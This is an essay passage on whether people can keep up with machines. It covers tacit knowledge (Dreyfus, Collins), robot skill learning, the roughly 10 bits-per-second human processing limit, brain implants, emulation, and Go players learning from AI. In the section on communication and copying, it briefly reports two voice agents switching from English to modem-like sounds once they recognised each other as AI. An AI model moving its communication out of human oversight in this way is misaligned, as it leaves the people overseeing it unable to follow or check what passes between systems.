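In 2005 the Japanese electronics company Murata demonstrated Murata Boy, a robot about half a metre tall that could ride a small bicycle and stay upright even when it stopped. Unlike a human rider, it balanced with the help of a spinning disc in its body. In 2011 the Japanese robot builder Masahiko Yamaguchi showed a small humanoid that pedalled a bicycle and balanced by steering, much as a person does. Engineers had programmed these robots to measure the lean and correct it, so their success is good evidence for Collins's view that a machine can use rules that people cannot.

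A program can also learn to ride without anyone giving it such a rule. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target.

Few skills have physics as simple as the bicycle's, so learning matters more to the argument than the bicycle does. In the 1980s, many companies and researchers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. According to Cheng, these systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach, because specialists could state only the most regular part of what they knew. Engineers now write a procedure by which a network learns the skill. Ace learned its strokes this way, and nobody could have specified the 4.5 million numbers in its policy by hand. Ace's computer follows explicit instructions to multiply and add those numbers,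 but none of the instructions is a rule of table tennis.

This refutes the assumption that someone must be able to state a skill before a computer can have it. It also refutes the strongest conclusion people have drawn from Dreyfus, that a digital computer can never do what human experts do without rules. Dreyfus's criticism of the programs he discussed has held up much better. Engineers made progress on skilled movement largely by giving up on handwritten rules, as he would have advised.

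Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the method partly answers Dreyfus's objection. Rafiee and Sutton point out that a reinforcement learner collects its own experience by acting, and its actions affect what it perceives next. A system that only watches recordings lacks this. It might learn from video that a traffic light goes from green to yellow to red, but not what to do when the light breaks.

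Rafiee and Sutton also think something is still missing. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. They therefore ask whether an AI system can judge its own success, and whether the standard of success is its own. Ace learns from success and failure, but its engineers wrote the reward that defines success.

Ace can return a smash without caring whether it wins, so this difference doesn't seem to matter for a fixed task. It might matter more in unfamiliar situations. Any new situation resembles old ones in countless ways, and Dreyfus thought that people's goals and needs determine which resemblances count. A robot without needs of its own might then generalise badly, however well it moves. The failures of household robots in unfamiliar homes fit this explanation, but a shortage of varied training data would explain them equally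 well. Dreyfus's explanation will look weaker if success rates keep rising as companies add more homes and objects to the training data, and stronger if they level off well below human performance.

### Knowledge that comes from living in a society

To ride through a busy street, a cyclist needs balance but also has to know whether a driver's wave means "go ahead" and how much room local drivers leave. These conventions differ between cities and change over time, and Collins believes that people learn them only by taking part in society. He considers this the only kind of tacit knowledge that is hard to build into machines.

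Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, denies that collective tacit knowledge exists in the form Collins describes. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that Collins mistakes something merely social for something collective. People learn from one another, but it does not follow that a group holds shared knowledge beyond what its members have learned. If Turner is right, the prospects for machines look better, because a machine would need enough of the interactions from which each person learns, rather than access to a collective mind.

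Self-driving cars can handle a lot of social behaviour on city streets, even though nobody has brought them up in a society. Language models challenge Collins's view even more, because language is full of unwritten conventions about what to say to whom, and these models use most of them fluently. Collins has kept his position. He wrote in a 2024 article, quoted in *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024), that the new AI "has no primary socialisation", meaning the upbringing on which human moral understanding rests.

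A defender of Collins could add that language models learned their conventions from text that socialised people wrote, and will need more such text as the conventions change. The models do therefore depend on people for this knowledge, as people depend on each other, but that does not show that machines cannot have it.

Collective knowledge is not a reason to expect a lasting human lead in physical skills as such, because it matters as much in writing a tactful letter as in cycling through traffic. If Collins is right, humans will keep a lead in some social activities, whether physical or information processing, but machines will be able to match purely bodily skills.

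### Where recent writers look for a lasting advantage

Stewart expects AI to become "smarter, faster, stronger, and better than human beings at almost everything", including handling objects, so he accepts that machines can catch up with people in physical skills. He argues that the lasting human advantage lies in the central nervous system, which lets people feel pain, fear and love and so understand what their actions do to others. Without such feelings, an AI system could imitate empathy, as a psychopath can, but might stop whenever its calculations changed.

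Stewart argues that nobody could manufacture or simulate a nervous system, because the body is too complex and took billions of years to evolve. Complexity alone is weak evidence for this, since engineers can often reproduce what a living thing does without copying how it works. Stewart would call that imitation. But he also says that a nervous system has to be grown, and nothing in physics prevents engineers from growing one. His limit therefore applies to silicon machines, and it concerns feeling and ethics more than skill.

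Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, regard even the advantage people get from living in a body as "strictly provisional". The advantage they describe is a sense of physics, cause and social intention, rather than manual skill. People use this sense in situations so new that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. They expect AI systems that simulate the physical world to acquire it too, after which a machine could calculate risks that now call for intuition.

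This is a forecast within an economic model, not a finding about robots. Gemma tends to switch off the stove while someone is cooking, which suggests that the intuition is still some way off. The paper's account of how tacit knowledge might pass to machines is more persuasive. When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data, so the system can learn from their judgment even if they cannot explain it. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, because the experts are helping to train their own replacements. Remote operators who guide a robot's arms through a chore pass on physical skills in the same way.

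Rousse and Scapini accept the Dreyfus account of expertise, but they don't base their argument on the body either. They observe that generative AI currently threatens computer work more than crafts, and expect human experts to become "orchestrators" who direct AI systems and vouch for the results. Their main example is an accountant they call Maya, who had three months to build a revenue analysis system in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote code she could not have written, and she checked the results against her own spreadsheets. It sometimes gave her figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days, and her fifteen years of restaurant accounting helped her notice the mistake.

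Maya's story shows that tacit knowledge can be valuable for checking work as well as for doing it. But it is a single anonymised case from one author's consulting work, and a better model might not make those mistakes. The need for a person to take responsibility may last longer. Someone who delivers a piece of work promises to stand behind it, listen to complaints and put things right. Rousse and Scapini say that whether AI will ever be competent at this is "ultimately an empirical question", but they argue that people should not hand it over completely either way. Their argument, like a legal requirement for a signature, is little evidence of whether people or machines perform better.

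Catalini and colleagues also point out that if expertise grows out of years of practice, people need junior jobs in which to get that practice. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humans could therefore fall further behind machines partly because fewer people become experts.

### Scientists who work with their hands

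For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientific practitioners whose work depends on tacit knowledge about what they thought of AI. The participants worked in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience, biochemistry and primate behaviour, in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. They had 2 to 28 years of experience, though most were early in their careers. Where possible, the interviews took place at the lab bench, and participants walked the researchers through their tasks without performing them live.

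Nearly all the scientists used AI mainly at a desk, for programming, planning or writing. A few had found it helpful elsewhere, including a primate researcher who asked ChatGPT by voice which blade to use to cut acrylic glass. Hou and colleagues found three reasons the scientists did not use AI more for physical work.

One reason was that a wrong answer from a chatbot could waste months of work. A neuroscientist described spending six months acquiring and training rats and three months building implants, followed by surgery that could last eight to 16 hours. Another reason was that AI was hard to use in the workplace, since clean rooms ban phones and laptops, and a scientist wearing contaminated gloves cannot type. Better reliability and equipment could remove both obstacles.

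The remaining reason was that the scientists doubted AI could match their tacit knowledge. Their examples fall under all three of Collins's headings. Much of what they called "tribal knowledge" is relational, because laboratories have their own procedures, which people have recorded badly or not at all. Several participants wanted an AI assistant to record this knowledge, so they evidently thought a machine could hold it. Positioning a wire thinner than a human hair is somatic, and the primate researcher's ability to tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight probably is too. He said computer vision could not yet do this well enough for his data. Deciding whether a measurement is good enough to keep looks more collective, because the answer depends partly on the standards of the field, and a fusion scientist said there was not always a clear right or wrong.

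These are opinions about the tools that the participants knew, mostly chatbots, and nobody tested a machine on the tasks. The participants were probably more open to AI than scientists in general, which gives their doubts a little more weight. Still, the doubts were often about whether automation was worthwhile. One laboratory considered automating the placement of fragile organoids, tiny clumps of living tissue, under a microscope. It kept a person on the job because a person can handle accidents, such as by picking up a dropped pipette, replacing it and perhaps changing gloves. The scientist who described this added that some tasks may come up only once, so training a machine for them would not be worth the trouble.

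## How fast people process information, and whether implants could change it

The asymmetry claim also holds that people cannot catch up with machines at information processing, however hard they train. The best-known evidence of a fixed human limit comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million.

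### Ten bits per second

To estimate throughput, Zheng and Meister counted only choices that matter for the task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts, but small differences in how hard it is pressed do not, because they don't change the text.

A fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If the typist were choosing among 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, for a total of 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about 1 bit. The rate is therefore

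2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists do depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

The general formula is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's next action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. The subtraction removes mistakes and meaningless variation. For a typist who makes no errors, H(A|C) is zero, because the manuscript determines the next keystroke.

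In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that information also enters the brain at about 10 bits per second, in reply to the objection that typing may only show how fast fingers can move. Blindfolded cube solving is a good test because the player studies a Rubik's cube before putting on a blindfold and solving it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

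The cube solver has to remember the arrangement for only a few seconds, while card memorisers have to wait five minutes before recalling the order of a shuffled pack. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, which gives 17.7 bits per second, no lower than the cube solver's rate despite the longer wait.

Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from almost a century of research and competitions:

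| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
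| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figures differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some rest on rough assumptions. For the strategy game StarCraft, Zheng and Meister credited each keystroke with as much information as a typist's. The figure for speech is too high because it still includes some of the redundancy in language. The estimates for reading and typing both assume 1 bit per character, and reading comes out about three or four times as fast. Fingers may therefore slow people down somewhat, but not by a factor of a hundred.

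The senses take in far more information. One cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and conclude that people use about one bit in every 100 million. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the typing figure leaves out predictable information, while the eye figure counts every cone separately even though neighbouring cones often detect nearly the same thing. The ratio also depends on where the signal is measured. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about 10⁷ bits per second for the signal that leaves the eye, which is still a million times the rate of typing.

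Nobody knows why people process information so slowly. The brain has billions of neurons, yet a whole person processes only about 10 bits per second, which a single neuron can transmit. Part of the explanation is that deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that it is a deep mystery why they can't.

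Zheng and Meister conclude that "machines will excel at any task currently performed by humans", because computing power doubles every two years. They expect engineers eventually to rebuild roads for cars that process kilobits per second. People should then stay off those roads, they say, as snails should stay off motorways today.

This conclusion has much weaker support than the measurements. More computing power has not yet produced a robot that can reliably clear a table. A low rate of output also matters only in tasks that demand a high one. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits per second. This is far below the rate people can achieve, so their output rate doesn't explain why they lose to machines at chess. They lose because of the thinking behind each move, since even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

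### Movement without deliberate thought

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and memories. But he told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. If researchers counted those, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a published comment. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of a person's throughput.

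People control some skilled movements without being aware of what guides them. *The biological function of consciousness* describes an experiment in which two researchers used a hammer to hit a flashing point of light. When the flash came during a rapid eye movement, they did not consciously see it, yet they hit it as quickly and accurately as when they saw it. Such control can also be fast. Smeets, Oostwoud Wijdenes and Brenner (2016) put the delay before vision corrects an arm movement at about 100 milliseconds, roughly the time nerve signals take to travel from the eye to the arm. Elite table tennis players need more than twice as long to react to a ball.

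It is harder to say how many bits this control involves, though control theory gives a minimum for some cases. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) discusses the data rate theorem, which sets a lower limit on the information any controller needs to stabilise an unstable system. If a small error grows in proportion to e^(λt), the limit is λ/ln 2 bits per second. For a bicycle and rider treated as a single weight at a height h of one metre, λ is √(g/h), or about 3.1 per second, so balancing takes at least 4.5 bits per second. That would be nearly half of a total capacity of 10 bits per second, yet cyclists can chat as they ride. This suggests that balance draws on separate capacity, but a minimum for an idealised bicycle does not establish a "vastly higher" rate.

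Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates a much larger number. It divides the body into 14 major joints, allows each joint 10 positions, and updates the positions 10 times a second. Each position takes log₂10, or 3.32 bits, so describing a person's posture takes 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This repeats the mistake of treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely. An elbow cannot jump from one position to any other in a tenth of a second, and many small differences in posture do not affect what the person is doing. The true figure for movement probably lies between these two calculations, but nobody has measured it for the whole body.

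If controlling movement counts as information processing, then much of human information processing is physical skill, and the line between the two domains becomes less clear. The limit of 10 bits per second then applies to deliberate choices, whether choosing a word or deciding where to put a plate, while practised control of the body has a different limit. This distinction fits human strengths better than a division between body and mind, because people are good at chores that require many small adjustments at once and slow at reading text one word after another.

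The objection does not show that people have higher throughput than machines. By Paradromics' generous counting method, the table tennis robot Ace, which has eight joints and issues 1,000 commands a second, would have a throughput of about 27,000 bits per second. And no one has found a way to use the brain's capacity for balance to read faster.

### Where the machine lead lies

In Erdil's example, a language model reads 50,000 words in 10 seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs three hours and 20 minutes, which is 1,200 times as long. Someone who skims at 700 words a minute still needs more than an hour and understands less. A person may understand the text better than the model, but no amount of practice will let anyone read it in 10 seconds.

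In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. Their hardware could have faster parts, faster internal signals, more parts, larger memories and greater reliability. Their owners could also edit and copy their software, and copies could share memories and goals. Some of these advantages explain much more of the current machine lead than others.

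Computing power explains little of the gap between people and machines in processing information. Erdil's estimate for the brain starts from 100 trillion synapses, each firing between one and 100 times a second. Counting each firing as one operation gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at the precision common in AI, which is in the middle of that range. But *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and stresses that there is no standard answer, because researchers disagree about which events in a neuron count as operations. Across both estimates, a single H100 could have anywhere from a hundredth of the brain's computing power to ten times as much.

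Chips are also limited by how fast they can move data. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), every two years their peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which they can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 240-fold and 10-fold, so chips are often idle until data arrives.

The brain is also still more energy-efficient than AI chips. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that it performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fell below the lower figure. An H100 drawing 700 watts performs about 1.4 trillion operations per second for each watt. But this gap is narrowing and may disappear within a decade.

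Signal speed gives machines a clearer advantage. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips run billions of cycles. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) cautiously estimates that computer hardware is a million times faster. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation.

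A chip's faster parts don't necessarily make it faster than the brain by the same factor, because the brain's slow parts all work at once, whereas a chip has far fewer units and uses them over and over. If a chip and a brain perform the same total number of operations per second, a program that needs as many operations as the brain would run at about the brain's speed, even if the chip's parts are a million times faster. Fast parts help most when each step depends on the one before, or when a machine has to react quickly. A language model reads faster than a person largely because it takes in many words of its input in parallel, while a person reads them in order.

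Fast signals also allow a machine to be very large. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal would take 0.8 seconds to cross a brain 100 metres wide. Light crosses a data centre of that size in less than a millionth of a second. While the skull limits the size of a brain, engineers can therefore add thousands of chips to one system.

Machines have a large advantage in exact memory. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the classic finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Long-term memory is much larger, but Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that it is limited too. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, so the limit is how fast people learn, not their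 storage space.

This calculation assumes that people store in memory only what they deliberately attend to. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing alternative, but Sauerbrei's objection applies here too, since a child who learns to walk is also storing something. Machines also may not have more experience than people in every sense. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has encountered between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, at least a thousand times fewer than a large language model. But they also cite an estimate by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text in the largest training sets.

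### Communication and copying

Once people have learned something, they can pass it on only slowly. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how much a system computes with how much it can communicate:

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (operations per second) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Communicating (bits per second) | 10⁹ | 100 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

Lawrence's figure for a person's computing estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain, and he gives it with a question mark. Newer, lower estimates reduce the contrast between people and machines, but it remains enormous. An H100 can exchange about 7 × 10¹² bits per second with neighbouring chips, so its ratio of operations to bits communicated is around 140. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and communicates at 10 bits per second has a ratio of 10¹⁴.

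People cannot make up for slow reading by dividing a text among themselves. If 1,200 people split a 50,000-word text, each would have about 42 words to read, and all of them would finish in 10 seconds. But none of them would know the whole text, and telling one another what they had read would take hours. Chips that divide up a text can combine their results almost immediately. AI systems also do not have to use a human language with each other. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

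Copying is the extreme case. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. A link that carries 10 billion bits per second can transfer it in about 13 minutes, and the copy has everything the original has learned. At 10 bits per second, the transfer would take 25,000 years. People can teach without sending every connection in their brains, because a pupil already shares a language and much knowledge with the teacher. Still, Hendrycks points out that producing a new adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing and schooling.

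Machines also have this advantage in physical skills. Ace's policy has 4.5 million weights, so at four bytes each it would fit into 18 megabytes. An engineer could copy it to a second arm of the same design in moments, although the arm would still need calibrating and the court would need its cameras. If one robot learns to fold shirts as well as the best human, its maker can soon sell thousands that do the same, whereas each person has to learn separately. The ease of copying makes any human lead in physical skill more fragile, and it supports the asymmetry claim for both physical skills and information processing.

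### What implants can do now

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into text or commands. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that an implant could fix it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

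Existing implants are for people with paralysis. Surgeons place electrodes in an area of the brain that controls movement, and software learns which patterns of activity accompany an attempt to write a letter or say a word. The table gives several published speeds in bits, assuming 1 bit per character and five characters per word.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
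| Speech implant, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Both of these speech implants got about a quarter of the words wrong when the user could choose from a large vocabulary, so their real rates are lower than their raw speeds. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reached 97.5% accuracy, but the user spoke at only about 32 words a minute. These devices can transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but none lets a person communicate faster than an ordinary speaker.

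Interfaces that don't require surgery are slower than implants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people selected targets at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the Brainfingers interface, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates the limits of another kind of interface, which detects the brain's response when a chosen character flashes on a screen. A grid of 36 characters allows log₂36, or 5.17 bits per selection, and flashing every row and column once takes 1.5 seconds. In practice, the system usually needs at least two rounds, or three seconds. The maximum is therefore between 1.7 and 3.4 bits per second if all characters are equally likely, but only 0.3 to 0.7 for English text at 1 bit per character. Figures for such devices are easy to inflate because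 many of them assume that all characters are equally likely.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that in a device test, the company's Connexus implant transferred more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times the rate first reported for implants such as Neuralink's. A poster, Paradromics (2025), gives the delay as 56 milliseconds and lists a clinical study as awaiting regulatory approval. The benchmark measures how quickly and accurately software can decode neural signals, and it doesn't show that a person could express 200 bits of meaning per second. Paradromics acknowledges that Zheng and Meister's findings seem to undermine the hope that a slow body is holding back a fast mind, even though the company has a commercial interest in that hope.

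### Why more electrodes may not be enough

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026), Jiang argues that better implants will bring diminishing returns. Jiang separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: the raw activity an implant can record, the part of it that software can decode into distinguishable states, and the states the user can select and confirm to express what they mean. More electrodes directly increase only the first.

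The first improvements can be large, because the implant bypasses damaged nerves and additional electrodes reduce errors. After that, the person becomes the limiting factor. A speech implant might detect words that the user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back, but sending them all out would produce more text without communicating more of what the user wanted to say. Software can help by predicting the next word, but the user still has to accept it.

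Jiang also doubts that the brain forms intentions much faster than the body can express them. Brains evolved to control bodies, and muscles respond at similar speeds across mammals. Some brain rhythms have also kept almost the same frequencies, even though mammalian brains differ several thousandfold in size. Jiang takes this as a sign that the timing of thought is tied to the timing of movement. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a rhythm's frequency does not determine how much information the brain handles in each cycle. Jiang accepts that how fast the brain forms intentions remains an empirical question.

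Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but added that nobody really knows why it exists. The limit could be fundamental to how brains work, or it could depend on some part that engineers might one day supplement. Current implants haven't exceeded 10 bits per second, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because engineers designed them to restore lost abilities, and none has yet matched an uninjured speaker.

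Implants could in theory also put information into the brain. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up learning but rejects the idea of uploading a physical skill. A pattern of activity from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, so the recipient would still need to practise. This is another way copying a skill between people differs from copying it between two identical robot arms. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas directly into memory. This possibility matters most for information processing, but no one has demonstrated it.

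### Enhanced and emulated people

Genetic enhancement would change the brain before it develops. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise average IQ by up to about 11.5 points, if genes could be used to predict intelligence very well. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors available then. Editing many genes at once might raise IQ more, but this is speculative, and nobody knows whether it would be safe.

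Even a large gain in intelligence might not raise throughput much. In the typing study that Zheng and Meister used, the average volunteer typed 51 words a minute and a small minority reached 120 or more. If genetic enhancement brought everyone to that minority's level, average typing speed would a little more than double, but the gap between human and machine reading speed is more than a thousandfold. Enhanced people might still make better use of their 10 bits per second, which in science could matter more than speed.

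A more radical idea is brain emulation, in which researchers would map a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that simplified models of a worm's or a fly's brain are within reach of modern graphics chips, that a mouse's would probably need a small group of them, and that a human's would need a large cluster. These estimates cover only computing power. Researchers would also have to map the connections in a human brain and work out how each neuron behaves. They cannot yet do this, and no known method would make it possible to emulate a person.

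If emulating a person did become possible, the emulation could have many of the advantages on Bostrom's list. With enough chips, it might run 1,000 times as fast as the original person and read 50,000 words in 12 seconds. Its owner could also copy it after it had learned a profession. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that individuals are hard to count when computers can clone them, so a thousand copies of one accountant might count as a thousand people or as one person doing a thousand jobs.

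This would refute the asymmetry claim only if the emulation is a human. Someone who thinks that a person consists of their memories, character and way of thinking could say that it is, and that humans can therefore match a machine's speed and copying in principle. But the strict form of the claim covers only people with unmodified brains and no computing tools, which excludes the emulation. It would count instead as a machine that has learned everything one person knew, and the original person would still take more than three hours to read the text.

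## Chess and Go: have people caught up by learning from machines?

Since nobody can yet upgrade a human brain in these ways, people can only catch up by learning. The longest record of such attempts is in chess and Go. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Players of both games can now practise at home against programs far stronger than any champion.

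### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player rated 800 points below the opponent, the power is 10², or 100, so the expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. Over 100 games, that could be one win and 99 losses, or two draws and 98 losses.

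After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is 10 for top players. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen lost almost 20 rating points at an event in Budapest, so he must have scored nearly two points less than expected. He was still first in the world in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind.

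Chess programs, called engines, have much higher ratings than human players. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, lists the latest release of the engine Stockfish at 3905. That is 1,101 points above Carlsen, who would be expected to score about 0.18% against it, or one point in 570 games.

But this subtraction isn't really legitimate, because people and engines get their ratings from separate pools of games. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and people could put both on one scale, and engines and people now rarely play each other in serious competition. Pohl simply sets Stockfish 19 at 3905, and calls the unit "Celo" to avoid suggesting a human equivalent.

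Other testers report different ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one chess variant and 3829 for another. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test engines, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May for standard chess at fast time limits. Carlsen's expected score ranges from 0.06% to 0.34%, depending on which of these ratings is used. Stockfish is undoubtedly stronger, but the exact size of the gap is unknown.

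Within a single pool, the formula predicts scores well. Stockfish 18 is 30 points below Stockfish 19 on Pohl's list, which gives it an expected score of 45.7%, and it scored 45.8%. One engine on Banks's lists scored 9.3% against opponents that were on average 392 points stronger, and the formula gives 9.5%. Some agreement is guaranteed, because the testers calculate the ratings from the same games.

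Engines are still improving. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 (June 2023) and version 19 (September 2026). Pohl starts the games from positions that favour one side, because top engines otherwise draw most of their games. The gain would probably look smaller from equal positions.

Human players' ratings can't show whether people have improved too. If every grandmaster became stronger by the same amount, their results against one another, and so their ratings, would stay the same. To detect such an improvement, researchers have to judge the quality of the moves.

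### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, did this for about 5.86 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Their judge was KataGo, a free Go program that is much stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality of the human move is

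100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

so a move that lowers the chance of winning by three percentage points scores 97%.

Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points after 2016–2017, when AlphaGo won its match and other programs of similar strength appeared. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so a gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who has not improved.

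Shin and colleagues also identified the novel move in each game, which they defined as the first move to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the collection contained. After 2016, players made novel moves earlier in the game, and these moves improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as other moves. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points.

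Players might simply have memorised the computer's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so a player cannot have memorised the answer. These moves had improved too.
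- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, and found the same improvement.
- They added 600,000 moves by a program to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a move copied from a computer would be less likely to count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together, these tests make it very likely that players learned something they could apply to new positions. They do not show what caused the improvement, because every professional was exposed to the new programs at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether novelty itself led to better play. Still, a coincidence seems unlikely, since the quality of play had barely changed in the previous 66 years.

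Players may not improve just by watching a stronger one. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that Go professionals improved once they could see how an AI program evaluated alternatives, rather than only which moves it played. This would explain why the clearest gains came after strong programs became available to everyone, rather than right after AlphaGo's match. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) tries to measure how tense a position is by making trial moves and recording how much they change KataGo's forecast of who will own each part of the board.

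Professionals have therefore moved closer to a fixed version of KataGo in the opening. This progress is limited, since a full game often lasts more than 200 moves, most of which the study did not cover, and Go programs have also kept improving. Even with better opening moves, professionals still cannot beat a top program by ordinary play.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Go professionals worked out for themselves what to learn from their programs. Researchers have also tried to find ideas in a program directly and teach them to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

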